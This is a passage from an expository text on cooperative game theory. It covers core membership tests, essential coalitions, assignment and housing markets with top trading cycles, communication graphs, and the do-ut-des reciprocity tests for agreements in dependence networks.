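The guarantee is correct, but it concerns the wrong coalitions, because two people can arrange to leave much more easily than fifty can. Balcan and colleagues suggest sampling from coalitions that have formed before, which is better if those coalitions are a good guide to which ones will form in future. In this example, it is simpler to include all 4,950 pairs of the hundred agents in the programme and sample only the larger groups.

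More samples would not remove the problem in general. Balkanski and colleagues study agents who share a cost, in a class of games that always have a core. They prove that no method using a polynomial number of uniformly drawn coalitions can guarantee that every group pays at most 1.9 times what it would pay alone, or any other multiple below 2. Unlimited computing time would not help, because the sample does not contain the necessary information.

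Rare mistakes about what coalitions are worth can matter just as much. In an example from Harris and colleagues, applied here to twenty agents, a coalition is really worth 1 if it contains all of the first ten agents, but the estimate also gives 1 to any coalition containing all of the last ten. (Their formula has "and" where the example needs "or".) The estimate is wrong for only about one coalition in a thousand. The true core is non-empty, but in the estimated game two separate groups each seem able to make 1, which is all there is to share, so at least one of them must be ½ or more short. In their experiments, Harris and colleagues measure shortfalls at the 99th percentile of randomly drawn coalitions, because a single lucky answer from the model could otherwise dominate the result. This is reasonable with noisy data, but it also excludes the rare coalitions that could matter most.

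### When a screen saves work

Screening out candidate outcomes before the full test also takes work. Let c be the work of screening one candidate, t the work of the full test, and r the share of candidates that the screen removes. Screening first takes c + (1 − r)t per candidate on average instead of t, so it saves work exactly when c < rt.

With twenty agents and an unstructured table of worths, the full test can take about a million comparisons per candidate. A screen that follows the arrows of a dependence network checks at most 380 arrows, so it can save work overall even if it removes only one candidate in a thousand. If a maximum-flow calculation already settles membership quickly, the same screen may be a waste of time. The formula also overstates the savings from screens that remove only obviously bad candidates, because the full test stops at the first blocking coalition and might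 have rejected those candidates after a few comparisons anyway.

A polynomial-time screen probably cannot cut the list of objecting coalitions to polynomial length in every graph game without changing the core. If it could, checking the remaining coalitions would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. When a core is empty, n coalitions are enough to prove it, but even those are hard to find.

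A lossless screen therefore has to use some structure that not every game has, such as agents who depend on only a few others. Sauro and colleagues use dependence networks for Boolean games to concentrate on some of the agents and to rule out actions in advance. Their experiments show that this speeds up computing the core.

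## Leaving out objecting coalitions without changing the core

If the set of candidates A stays the same, shortening the list F of objecting coalitions can add allocations to the set that passes but can't remove any (see the first section). The core is therefore empty if no allocation passes the shorter test, but it may also be empty even if some do.

When the warehouse firms' joint saving is only 100, the core is empty, but leaving out a coalition can hide this. Suppose the analyst leaves out the coalition of firms 2 and 3, perhaps because it is the weakest pair. The allocation (60, 25, 15) then passes, since firms 1 and 2 get 85 and could make 80, and firms 1 and 3 get 75 and could make 70. But firms 2 and 3 get 40 and could make 60, so they would object.

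The remaining conditions allow firm 2 at most 30 and firm 3 at most 20, so together they never get more than 50. The allocations that pass the short test form a rectangle, and firms 2 and 3, the pair left out of the test, would block every one of them.

### Coalitions that add nothing

Leaving out a coalition is lossless if the conditions that remain imply the missing one. The simplest case is a coalition that could do just as well by splitting up. Suppose S divides into smaller coalitions S₁, …, S_k with no members in common, all of them still on the list, and

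v(S) ≤ v(S₁) + … + v(S_k).

If none of the parts blocks an allocation x, then S doesn't either, because

x(S) = x(S₁) + … + x(S_k) ≥ v(S₁) + … + v(S_k) ≥ v(S).

Solymosi (2019), in *Weighted nucleoli and dually essential coalitions*, calls such a coalition inessential and all others essential. The analyst can drop all the inessential coalitions at once, because if a part of S is itself inessential, its own parts can replace it. These replacements must end, since the parts keep getting smaller. Single agents cannot be split, so they are always essential.

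The parts may also overlap, as long as they have balanced weights. Suppose a fourth firm enters the market, so that firms 1, 2 and 3 are no longer the grand coalition but can still make 100 together. Their coalition is essential, because they would make at most 80 by splitting up. Yet its condition is redundant, because any allocation that satisfies the three pairs already gives these firms at least 105. A coalition is vital if it is worth more than every such weighted combination of its parts, and Huberman (1978), in *The Nucleolus and the Essential Coalitions*, credits Gillies with showing that the core depends only on the vital coalitions. Checking whether a coalition is vital generally takes a linear programme, whereas essential coalitions can often be identified from the structure of the problem.

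The fixed total v(N) makes other conditions redundant. If S must get at least v(S), everyone else can get at most v(N) − v(S). In the original warehouse game, with 120 to divide, this limited the three firms to 60, 50 and 40. Firms 1 and 2 can get at most 110 between them, which leaves firm 3 at least 10. The condition that firm 3 gets at least zero therefore needs no separate check, and the same is true for the other two firms. Solymosi develops this into a general test by applying the idea of an inessential coalition to the maximums.

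Combining the two reductions without further checks can change the core, because each removal has to be justified by coalitions that are still on the list. Suppose three agents can make 1 each on their own, 2 in any pair and 3 all together, so that the only stable allocation is (1, 1, 1). The analyst can drop the pairs, which are inessential. The analyst can instead drop the single agents, because if every pair gets at least 2 of the 3, nobody gets more than 1, and so everybody gets exactly 1. Dropping both sets leaves no conditions, and any division of the 3 passes.

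Leaving out coalitions that don't affect the core can still give the wrong answer for the least core. Suppose a single agent makes 1, a pair makes 2, and all three agents together also make only 2 because they get in each other's way. The core is empty. If the analyst ignores the inessential pairs and splits the 2 equally, each agent is ⅓ short, and an exit cost of ⅓ seems enough to keep the group together. But each pair gets 1⅓ and could make 2, so the exit cost has to be ⅔.

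Solymosi proves that the inessential coalitions are redundant for the least core whenever the core is non-empty. They are redundant in every game if the exit cost is charged to each departing member instead of to the coalition. In this example, the correct charge is ⅓ per member with or without the pairs. Huberman shows that the essential coalitions are enough to determine the nucleolus if the core is non-empty.

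### Buyers and sellers

A market where everyone trades with at most one partner has very few essential coalitions. Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, describe a property market where each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. If seller i values their house at cᵢ and buyer j values it at h_ij, the two can gain h_ij − cᵢ by trading, or nothing if this is negative. A group of only buyers or only sellers gains nothing.

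A larger group can do no better than split into trading pairs and add up the gains, so every coalition other than the buyer-seller pairs and the single agents is inessential. Ten buyers and ten sellers can form 1,048,575 coalitions, but it is enough to check the 100 pairs and 20 single agents, and that the payoffs add up to v(N).

One of Shapley and Shubik's examples has three sellers and three buyers, with these gains from trade:

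| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1** | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| **Seller 2** | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| **Seller 3** | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the best matching, seller 1 is paired with buyer 2, seller 2 with buyer 3 and seller 3 with buyer 1, for a total of 16. This matching leaves out the most valuable pair, seller 2 and buyer 2. Suppose the sellers get 4, 5 and 0 and the buyers get 2, 4 and 1. Seller 2 and buyer 2 then have 9 between them, exactly what they could make together. The other eight pairs also get at least their worth and nobody gets less than zero, so the allocation is in the core. Checking this took 15 comparisons, one for each of the nine pairs and six individuals, instead of one for each of the 63 coalitions.

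The core of an assignment game is never empty. The linear programme for the smallest stable total needs only the conditions for pairs and single agents, and its dual finds the most valuable way to divide the agents' time among possible partners. In the warehouse game, the best such arrangement had each pair working together for half the year. Between buyers and sellers, part-time arrangements are never worth more than the best full-time matching, so the smallest stable total is exactly v(N). The payoffs of each matched pair then add up to what that pair makes, so no money goes to third parties.

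Shapley and Shubik point out an apparent paradox that in a large market, the core may be easier to compute than the characteristic function. Computing the characteristic function requires finding the best matching for every mixed group, while the core requires only the best matching for the whole market.

These results depend on each agent having at most one partner. If firms can hire several workers, a firm with a whole team may be essential. Demange (2006), in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, gives three teams that can leave such a market without a stable outcome: firm 1 with workers 1 and 2, firm 2 with workers 2 and 3, and firm 1 with workers 1 and 3. Any two of these teams share a member, so only one can form at a time. If each team is worth 1, and any other group is worth 1 if it contains one of these teams and 0 otherwise, the core is empty because no agent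 belongs to all three teams.

### Swapping houses

In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described a market without money. Each agent owns one house, needs one house and ranks all the houses in the market. A coalition blocks an allocation if its members can redistribute only the houses they brought so that each member gets a house it strictly prefers to the one the allocation gives it.

If a coalition has such a plan, we can trace a path from any member to the owner of the house this member would take, then to the owner of the house that agent would take, and so on. Since no two members take the same house, the path can only close where it began. The agents on this loop pass houses only among themselves and all of them gain, so they could object without the rest of the coalition. So if any coalition blocks an allocation, a single trading cycle does too. Everyone in the cycle who gives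 up a house gets one back, which is the kind of exchange the do-ut-des property is meant to detect.

In *The core of housing markets from an agent's perspective* (Schlotter, Biró and Fleiner, 2021), the envy graph has an arrow from each agent to the original owner of every house the agent prefers to its assigned one. An allocation is in the core exactly when this graph has no directed cycle, which a computer can check in a single pass over the arrows.

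The program is fast because it searches directly for a trading cycle, not because it has fewer coalitions to check. Any group might form a trading cycle, depending on the agents' tastes, so the analyst cannot rule out any coalition in advance.

*Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) shortens the list of coalitions to check when some agents rank the houses identically. Suppose two agents in a blocking cycle have the same ranking, and call the one with the worse assigned house A and the other B. The house that B would get in the trade is better than B's assigned house, so it is also better than A's. A can take it directly, and the trade can go ahead without B or the agents between A and B. A shortest blocking cycle therefore never includes two agents with the same ranking. If twenty agents have only three different rankings, it is enough to check the 1,350 coalitions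 with at most three members.

### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Scarf also gave a procedure for finding a core allocation, called top trading cycles. David Gale invented it and, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), suggested it to Scarf at one of Scarf's early presentations of the model. It repeats three steps until no agents are left:

1. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite house among those still in the market.
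2. Follow the arrows until they return to an agent already visited. They must do so, because every agent points to someone and there are finitely many agents.
3. The agents in the cycle take the houses they point to and leave the market.

Take four agents with these rankings:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 1 (own) | House 4 |
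| 2 | House 1 | House 2 (own) | House 3 | House 4 |
| 3 | House 1 | House 4 | House 3 (own) | House 2 |
| 4 | House 3 | House 2 | House 4 (own) | House 1 |

In the first round, agents 1 and 2 point to each other, agent 3 points to agent 1, and agent 4 points to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 swap houses and leave. Agent 3's favourite house is gone, so it now points to agent 4, who still points to agent 3. Agents 3 and 4 swap houses, and the procedure ends. Agents 1, 2 and 4 have their first choices, and agent 3 has its second.

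The result is always in the core. When an agent leaves, it takes its favourite of the remaining houses, so any house it preferred belonged to someone who left in an earlier round. Every arrow in the envy graph therefore points to an earlier round, so the arrows cannot form a cycle. In the example, the only arrow is from agent 3 to agent 1. Schlotter and colleagues show that the procedure can run in time proportional to the length of the agents' preference lists.

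The core of this market contains one other allocation, in which all four agents trade in a ring. Agent 1 gets house 3, agent 3 gets house 4, agent 4 gets house 2 and agent 2 gets house 1. Agents 2 and 3 get the same houses as in the two swaps, but agents 1 and 4 each get their second choice instead of their first. Agents 1 and 4 would like to object, but the houses they want originally belong to agents 2 and 3, who would gain nothing by joining them.

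The ring is not in the strict core, where an objection needs only one member to gain and none to lose. Agents 1 and 2 can object by swapping, which gives agent 1 a better house and agent 2 the same house as before. Roth and Postlewaite (1977) prove in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that if no agent is indifferent between any two houses, the strict core contains exactly one allocation, the one that top trading cycles produces. Checking trading cycles is also enough to test the strict core, because if a coalition's plan makes one member better off and none worse off, the cycle containing that member is already an objection.

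Roth and Postlewaite also found that some core allocations become unstable once the agents have traded. Suppose the four agents carry out the ring trade. Agent 1 now owns house 3 and agent 4 owns house 2, and each prefers the other's house. They can swap without anyone else's consent, which moves the market to the allocation in the strict core.

The strict core can be empty when agents are indifferent between houses. Suppose agents 1 and 3 both want house 2, whose owner likes houses 1 and 3 equally and prefers either to house 2. The strict core is then empty, as it was for the driver with one free seat. Zhang (2025), in *On the core of the Shapley-Scarf housing market model with full preferences*, notes that indifference is standard in models of kidney exchange, where patients may regard several compatible kidneys as equally good.

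Zhang proposes a test between the two cores. An indifferent agent may join an objection only if the coalition owns every house that the agent considers as good as its current one. In the example, agent 2 has received house 1 and could join agent 3 only if the two of them owned both house 1 and house 3. They don't own house 1, so the first swap stands. Zhang proves that at least one outcome always passes this test, and that no passing outcome can be improved for one agent without making another worse off. When the strict core is non-empty, the outcomes that pass are exactly those in the strict core.

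Some questions about the core are hard even though core membership can be tested quickly. Schlotter and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some core allocation gives a particular agent any house other than its own. The corresponding question is easy for the strict core. *The Strong Core of Housing Markets with Partial Order Preferences* (Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method that finds a strict core allocation with all required trades and no forbidden ones, or shows that none exists.

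### Agents who cannot meet

Some coalitions can be left out because they cannot form at all. In a model that Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, a graph links the agents who can communicate, and a coalition can form only if links among its own members connect them all. (The weighted graphs of earlier sections described what coalitions were worth, whereas these links show only who can act together.)

Suppose firm 1 deals with both of the other warehouse firms, but firms 2 and 3 can reach each other only through firm 1. With 100 to divide, the allocation (60, 25, 15) is then stable. The calculation that was mistaken at the start of this section is correct here, because firms 2 and 3 cannot earn their 60 as a pair.

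Albizuri and Sudhölter (2014) note in *On the Core of Games with Communication Structures* that this core is also the core of an ordinary game in which an unconnected coalition is worth the sum of the worths of its connected parts. Unconnected coalitions are therefore inessential, and the linear programme and the Bondareva-Shapley theorem apply as before.

How much work this saves depends on the graph. If twenty agents stand in a line and communicate only with their neighbours, the connected coalitions are the unbroken stretches of the line, and there are 210 of them. If the other nineteen agents are instead linked only to one central agent, the connected coalitions are all the groups that include the central agent, plus each of the other agents alone, for a total of 524,307.

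### Why trees have a core

Both of these graphs are trees, meaning that exactly one route connects any two agents. Trees guarantee a core if the game is superadditive. The proof also gives a way to compute a core allocation:

1. Choose any agent as the root. Every other agent then has a branch, consisting of itself and everyone whose route to the root passes through it. The root's branch is the whole tree.
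2. Pay each agent the worth of its branch minus the worths of the separate branches that begin just below it.

In the three-firm example, with firm 2 as the root, firm 3 gets 0, firm 1 gets 70 − 0 = 70 and firm 2 gets 100 − 70 = 30.

No connected coalition S blocks these payments, because its members together get at least v(S). Their total is the worth of the branch that starts at the member nearest the root, minus the worths of the branches that hang below S, since the worths of the branches that start at other members cancel out. The larger branch consists of S and the hanging branches, so by superadditivity it is worth at least v(S) plus the worths of the hanging branches.

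The allocation depends on the root. It is (100, 0, 0) with firm 1 as the root and (80, 0, 20) with firm 3. The average over all three roots, called the average tree solution, is (83⅓, 10, 6⅔), which is also in the core. Herings and colleagues (2010) note that the average tree solution always lies in the core of a superadditive game on a graph without cycles.

*Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games* (Le Breton, Owen and Weber, 1992) proves the result differently, by showing that every balanced collection of connected coalitions on a tree contains a partition of the agents. If a coalition C in the collection leaves somebody out, some link joins a member j of C to an outsider k. The weights of the coalitions containing j sum to 1, as do the weights of those containing k. Since C contains j but not k, another coalition in the collection must contain k but not j. It cannot overlap C, because the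 link between j and k is the only route between the two sides. Adding this coalition to C and repeating the argument gives a partition of all the agents. The argument can fail on other graphs, where a second route may let the two coalitions overlap.

A minimal balanced collection of connected coalitions is therefore a partition, with a weight of 1 on each part. The Bondareva-Shapley inequality then requires only that the grand coalition is worth at least as much as the groups in any partition combined, which superadditivity guarantees. Le Breton and colleagues show that minimal balanced collections of buyer-seller pairs and single agents in an assignment game are also partitions, although the links between buyers and sellers usually contain cycles. The difference is that these collections contain no groups larger than a pair.

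The guarantee fails when the communication graph has a cycle. Suppose four agents are linked in a ring, so any three of them are connected. Any three can make 1, all four together also make only 1, and smaller groups make nothing. Weights of ⅓ on each of the four groups of three are balanced, because each agent belongs to three of them. The weighted worths sum to 1⅓, which is more than the 1 that all four can make, so the core is empty. Le Breton and colleagues use the same construction for a cycle of any length to prove that only graphs without cycles have a core for every superadditive choice of worths. A game on a graph with cycles can still have a core, as the original warehouse game does.

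### Other limits on cooperation

A graph cannot describe some restrictions, such as a competition law that lets any two of three firms cooperate but not all three. In 1989, Ulrich Faigle studied games with restricted cooperation, in which the analyst lists the feasible coalitions and assigns worths only to those. Albizuri and Sudhölter treat Myerson's graphs as a special case of this model. If the grand coalition is feasible, the core consists of the divisions of v(N) that no listed coalition blocks, and the theorem about balanced weights holds with weights on the listed coalitions alone.

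The list of feasible coalitions in this model may not include single agents, so they need care. Suppose the only feasible coalitions are all three firms, which make 120, and firms 1 and 2, which make 80. The allocation (1,000, −900, 20) passes the core test because firms 1 and 2 get 100 in total, more than the 80 they could make without firm 3. Firm 2 would have to pay 900 and could not leave, because it is not on the list by itself. If it can stop taking part, it belongs on the list as a single agent with a worth of zero.

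A restriction can also change which outcomes are possible. Demange notes that when agents may split into several coalitions, a coalition removed from the list can neither object nor be part of the outcome. An earlier section described four agents for whom every task takes two people and is worth 1. If pairs can form, the only stable payoffs are ½ each, from two pairs that make 2 in total. If the law forbids pairs and groups of three, the four agents can make only 1 together, and every division of that 1 with no negative shares is stable. No set of payoffs is stable in both cases. The rule that a shorter list can only enlarge the core doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the possible outcomes stay the same.

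### Impossible and unlikely coalitions

Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, explain that a coalition might be inadmissible because its members have no link, because forming it costs too much, or because past history or a social taboo rules it out. They also mention weaker obstacles, as when a job seeker is less likely to join a company where nobody shares a language with her. An analyst can drop a coalition without further argument only if it cannot form. If it is merely unlikely, it could still make its members better off, and dropping it can make an empty core look non-empty. The Waseda bargaining experiment showed that even the pair with the least to divide can matter.

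The difficulty of forming a coalition can often be modeled as a cost. Suppose firms 2 and 3 would save 60 together, but would have to spend some of it on finding each other and drawing up a contract. With 100 to divide among all three firms, the core is still empty if the cost is below 10. At exactly 10, the pair is worth 50 and the core is the single allocation (50, 30, 20). The allocation (60, 25, 15) becomes stable only when the cost reaches 20.

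The same calculation can check a communication graph, which records who can talk now. At (60, 25, 15), firms 2 and 3 together receive 20 less than they could make as a pair, so they would gain from any introduction that cost them less than 20. If a broker can introduce them for 5, the missing link is not a reason to leave the pair out of the core test.

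## Screening agreements for reciprocity

Leaving out coalitions shortens the list of objectors, and the search can also start with fewer candidates. When agents trade favours, the candidates are agreements, and four agents with one goal each can easily have more than a hundred of them. We can quickly reject many of these because an agent gives help and gets nothing back.

In *Algorithms for finding coalitions exploiting a new reciprocity condition*, Boella, Sauro and van der Torre (2009) turn this idea into a test that a computer can run. They assume that agents care only about their own goals, that an agreement takes effect only if every member accepts it, and that nobody can break it afterwards. The test removes agreements that such agents would never make. Many rival agreements may pass, and the test does not select among them.

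### From power to a dependence network

The test comes from a theory of social power by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. If one agent can achieve something that another wants, it has a kind of power over the other agent, which depends on it. Jaime Sichman and Yves Demazeau used this idea to study exchanges between two agents. Sichman and Rosaria Conte later drew dependencies as a graph, which can also show longer chains of dependence.

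In Conte and Sichman's graphs, agents exchange only goals that they cannot achieve alone. Boella and colleagues drop this restriction because two agents may both gain by doing each other's chores even if each could do its own.

A dependence network has a node for each agent. Its arrows have the form (i, Q, g), where agent i wants goal g and the group Q undertakes to achieve it. To build one from a list of goals and abilities:

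1. For each goal, list the groups that can achieve it, including only agents who do part of the work.
2. Draw an arrow from the agent who wants the goal to each of these groups. If the group has several members, this is one joint arrow that points to all of them.
3. Leave out any goal that an agent would achieve entirely by itself, because it needs no agreement.

Suppose three neighbours have these goals:

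| Goal | Who wants it | Who can achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Move a piano | Neighbour 1 | Neighbours 2 and 3 together |
| Check a tax return | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 1 |
| Mow a lawn | Neighbour 3 | Neighbour 2 |

The network has three arrows: (1, {2, 3}, piano), (2, {1}, tax return) and (3, {2}, lawn). Neither neighbour 2 nor neighbour 3 can move the piano alone, so an agreement includes the whole joint arrow or none of it. If neighbours 2 and 4 could also move the piano together, the network would have a second arrow for the same goal.

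An agreement, which Boella and colleagues call a coalition, is a selection of these arrows. To keep the definitions simple, they assume that no two agents want the same goal.

### Two definitions of reciprocity

The Latin phrase *do ut des* means "I give so that you will give". An agreement has the do-ut-des property if no participant could gain by cutting it down. More exactly, an agreement fails if it is possible to drop some of its commitments so that

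- at least one participant keeps all its goals and has fewer obligations, and
- every agent who still contributes keeps all its goals.

In general, an agent could also gain by getting more goals for the same obligations, but dropping commitments never adds a goal. An agent that loses both a goal and an obligation does not count as gaining, because the test does not compare the value of a goal with the effort of helping.

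The other definition uses paths through the network. An agreement has the do-ut-des property if it meets two conditions:

1. No two groups undertake the same goal.
2. For every commitment, each contributor's own needs lead back to the goal it serves. That is, one can start at the contributor, follow an arrow to an agent it needs, then an arrow to an agent that one needs, and so on, until reaching the agent who wants the goal.

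Neighbour 3, for example, helps to move the piano. Neighbour 3 needs neighbour 2 for the lawn, neighbour 2 needs neighbour 1 for the tax return, and neighbour 1 wants the piano moved. A similar chain of needs links each of the other contributors back to their own contribution, so the agreement passes.

Boella and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the two definitions are equivalent. To see why, suppose an agent wants to drop one of its obligations and still get all its goals. The agents who help it must keep their own goals, or they would be worse off, and so must the agents who help them. The smaller agreement therefore has to include every commitment that the first agent's arrows lead to. The agent can drop the unwanted obligation without loss unless it is one of these commitments. An agreement with two groups assigned to the same goal fails both definitions, since one group could stop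 without anyone losing a goal.

*Analyzing Cooperation in Iterative Social Network Design* (Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2009) describes an exchange between computers in a research network. Node a needs somewhere to store a file, and node b needs help with a computation. If b stores the file and a does the computation, each contributor's arrow leads directly to the agent it helps, so the agreement passes. If either commitment were dropped, one node would be working without getting anything in return, and if both were dropped, neither would achieve its goal.

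If b stores the file and gets nothing, the agreement fails. Node b has no arrow of its own, so no path leads back to a, and b would be better off without the agreement. Boella, Sauro and van der Torre exclude such a simple gift earlier, because they require every agent in an agreement to contribute to some goal.

A gift is harder to spot when everyone gets something. Suppose a and b make their exchange, nodes c and d make another, and a also runs a program for c. All four nodes contribute and all four get something. But a and b depend only on each other, so a can drop the extra favour to c without losing anything. The exchange between a and b alone is the smaller agreement that proves this. Node c loses a goal, but a and b do not need its consent.

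An exchange can also be reciprocal when no two of its members could trade with each other. In an example from Boella and colleagues, a mother needs her tall son to replace a light bulb, the son needs his sister's help with trigonometry, and the sister needs their mother to buy her a skirt. A test limited to pairs would reject all three favours. The path test accepts them together because each favour is returned through the third person. For example, the sister helps her brother, and he helps their mother, who buys the sister a skirt.

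The test accepts this agreement whatever the skirt costs. It also rejects help given out of kindness, unless the analyst lists the helper's wish to help as a separate goal.

### Agreements that come apart

An agreement can be reciprocal and still consist of separate deals. Suppose agents 1 and 2 exchange favours, and so do agents 3 and 4. An agreement that combines both exchanges passes the do-ut-des test, but neither pair has any reason to wait for the other. The same is true if agent 2 exchanges favours with agent 1 and makes a separate exchange with agent 3. Agent 2 cares about both deals, but agents 1 and 3 each care about only one.

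Boella and colleagues argue that agents would make such deals separately. A smaller agreement takes less work to negotiate and monitor, and fewer agents can refuse it. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of refusing, a three-agent agreement takes effect 73% of the time and a two-agent agreement 81%.

The indecomposable do-ut-des property excludes agreements that come apart in this way. It has three conditions:

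1. No two groups undertake the same goal.
2. Starting from any agent and following the arrows, one can reach every arrow in the agreement.
3. No agent can divide its own arrows into two non-empty sets that lead to entirely separate parts of the agreement. When tracing where one set leads, one may leave that agent again only by an arrow in the same set.

The four agents in two pairs fail condition 2 because agent 1's arrows never lead to agents 3 and 4. The agreement in which agent 2 deals separately with agents 1 and 3 fails condition 3, because agent 2's arrow to each of them leads only to that agent's arrow back.

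Checking condition 3 directly can take a long time. An agent with k arrows can divide them in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 524,287 for twenty arrows. Boella and colleagues avoid the direct check by using two standard properties of graphs.

Replacing each joint arrow with ordinary arrows to all its members gives a directed graph. Condition 2 holds exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every agent can reach every other by following the arrows.

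To check condition 3, we ignore the direction of the arrows and look for articulation points, which are agents whose removal would disconnect some of the others. Boella and colleagues prove that in a strongly connected agreement, only an articulation point can divide the arrows into two separate sets. A strongly connected agreement with no articulation points therefore meets condition 3.

The converse is false because of joint arrows. Suppose neighbour 1 needs neighbours 2 and 3 to move the piano together and does one favour for each of them in return. Removing neighbour 1 disconnects the other two, so neighbour 1 is an articulation point. But neighbour 1 has only one arrow, which cannot be divided, so the agreement is indecomposable. If neighbour 1 instead wanted a separate favour from each, the undirected graph would be the same, but the agreement would split into two deals.

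### Checking one agreement

The complete check goes as follows:

1. Reject the agreement if two groups undertake the same goal.
2. Reject it if the directed graph is not strongly connected.
3. Divide the undirected graph into its biconnected components, the largest parts that have no articulation point of their own. Neighbouring parts meet at articulation points.
4. For each joint arrow that starts at an articulation point, merge all the parts it leads into.
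5. Accept the agreement if only one part remains.

In the piano example, step 3 produces two parts, one linking neighbours 1 and 2 and the other linking 1 and 3. The joint arrow leads into both parts, so step 4 merges them and the agreement passes. If the joint arrow were replaced by two separate favours, the parts would stay separate and the agreement would fail.

Let l be the number of ordinary arrows and m the number of agents. Checking strong connectivity and finding the biconnected components each take time proportional to l. Merging takes longest, because there may be almost l arrows to process, and each may involve up to m parts. The whole check therefore takes O(l·m) steps. With twenty agents and an arrow from each to every other, l·m is 380 × 20 = 7,600.

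The check is fast because it uses only information from inside the agreement, whereas a core test also depends on what the members could obtain elsewhere. Boella, Sauro and van der Torre (2005) had already defined a criterion of this kind in *Admissible Agreements among Goal-directed Agents*. An analyst can apply such a criterion while knowing only part of the system, but an agreement can pass even if one of its members has a much better offer from somebody else.

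### Finding every agreement that passes

The analyst usually starts with a large network of possible commitments and wants to find all the smaller agreements within it that pass. A network of l commitments has 2^l subsets, so checking every subset soon becomes impractical, however quick each check is. The search procedure of Boella and colleagues uses failed checks to avoid many of them:

1. If several groups could achieve the same goal, make a separate copy of the network for each choice of one group per goal.
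2. If a copy is not strongly connected, search each of its strongly connected components separately. If it has none, stop, because nothing in it can pass.
3. If it is strongly connected but comes apart at some agent, search each part separately.
4. If it passes, record it. Then remove each commitment in turn and search what is left.

In the paper's main example, agent 1 has two arrows, a joint one to agents 4 and 5 and another to agent 3. The whole network has seven commitments and therefore 2⁷ − 1 = 127 nonempty sub-agreements. It is strongly connected, but it can be split at agent 1 into two parts, with four and three commitments. No agreement that combines commitments from both parts can be indecomposable, so the first check leaves at most 2⁴ + 2³ = 24 sub-agreements to search.

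Further failures shorten the search, so the procedure examines only 16 of the 128 sub-agreements, or 12.5%. It finds four that pass: both parts and two smaller agreements inside the four-commitment part. Joining the three-commitment part to any of the other three agreements also gives a reciprocal agreement, but a decomposable one. The procedure reaches one sub-agreement twice, so storing earlier results could save a little more work.

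The savings depend on how easily the network breaks up. If twenty commitments separate into two parts of ten, at most 2,048 sub-agreements remain out of more than a million. When a network is not strongly connected, the search loses at least one commitment, which still halves the number of possibilities. Removing a joint arrow can help even more because it may cut several connections at once.

A dense network offers few such savings, and in the worst case no procedure could be fast, because the list of agreements it must produce is exponentially long. Suppose each agent has a separate goal for every other agent to achieve. Any ring of agents in which each helps the next is then an indecomposable agreement. There are 84 such rings with five agents and 1,112,073 with ten, and many other agreements pass too.

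### Trading chips

Boella and colleagues also try their tests on a simplified version of a game by Barbara Grosz and others. Each of four agents has two coloured boxes and two coloured chips, and its only goal is to fill each box with a chip of the same colour. There are exactly enough chips for all four to succeed, but they have to trade.

| Agent | Boxes | Chips | Groups that can fill both boxes |
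|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, red | Red, green | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| 2 | Red, green | Blue, blue | {1}, {4}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | Blue, green | Red, blue | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} |
| 4 | Blue, blue | Red, green | {2}, {2, 3} |

Every member of a listed group supplies at least one chip. An agent's own chips can count towards its goal, so agents 1 and 3 can together fill agent 1's boxes.

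Commitments are compatible only if they don't use the same chip twice. Agent 1 cannot give agent 2 both a red chip and a green one while also putting a red chip in its own box, because it has only one red chip. A candidate agreement is a compatible set of commitments with at most one group for each goal.

The paper counts 157 candidates, but a recount from the list of groups gives 124, leaving out the empty agreement. In an agreement that achieves all four goals, for example, there are three ways to supply agent 1's two red chips. The last red chip goes to agent 2 with either of the two green ones. The other green chip goes to agent 3, with a blue chip from agent 2 or agent 3, and agent 4 gets the last two blue chips. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 agreements. The full count is:

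| Goals achieved | Candidates | Do-ut-des | Indecomposable do-ut-des |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 124 | 14 | 13 |

The recount confirms the paper's totals of 14 and 13. The do-ut-des test therefore keeps about 11% of the candidates, whereas the paper gives 9%. The paper's table lists the group {1, 4} twice for agent 2 and omits {3, 4}. This must be a misprint, because without {3, 4} only 12 agreements would pass the do-ut-des test.

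No agreement that achieves exactly three goals passes, because the agent left out always has to give up a chip. For instance, if agent 4 is left out, agents 1 and 2 need all three red chips, one of which belongs to agent 4.

Two exchanges between pairs do pass. Agent 1 can swap its green chip for agent 3's red one, which completes both agents' boxes. Agent 2 can swap its two blue chips for agent 4's red and green ones. The two swaps combined form an agreement that achieves all four goals, and it is the only one of the twelve that is decomposable. The agents lose nothing if it is rejected, since they can make the two swaps separately.

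The other eleven agreements also fill every box, so reciprocity gives no reason to prefer one of them. Boella, van der Torre and Villata handle such rivals with argumentation theory, a formal account of how arguments defeat one another. Candidates that cannot both go ahead attack each other, and an extra argument can cancel one of the attacks, making one candidate preferable. But the analyst has to supply that preference, because the dependence network does not contain it.

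### Members who do nothing

The tests can go wrong if the analyst lists a group member that does none of the work. This mistake is easy to make because, in many formal accounts of power, if a group can achieve a goal, any larger group containing it can too. Boella and colleagues give the example of Coalition Logic, a formal language for describing what groups can bring about. If node b can store a file by itself in a network of ten nodes, it belongs to 512 groups that can store the file in this sense, and 511 of them include at least one member that has nothing to do.

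Suppose nodes a and b exchange storage for computation as before, but the analyst lists b and an idle node c as the group that stores the file. Node c then appears to contribute and get nothing in return, so the test rejects a good exchange.

The mistake can also make a bad agreement pass. Suppose c wants a program run, and a would run it. Since c does nothing for anyone, this is a gift, and the do-ut-des test should reject it. But if c appears in the group that stores a's file, there are arrows from a to c and from c to a, so the agreement passes.

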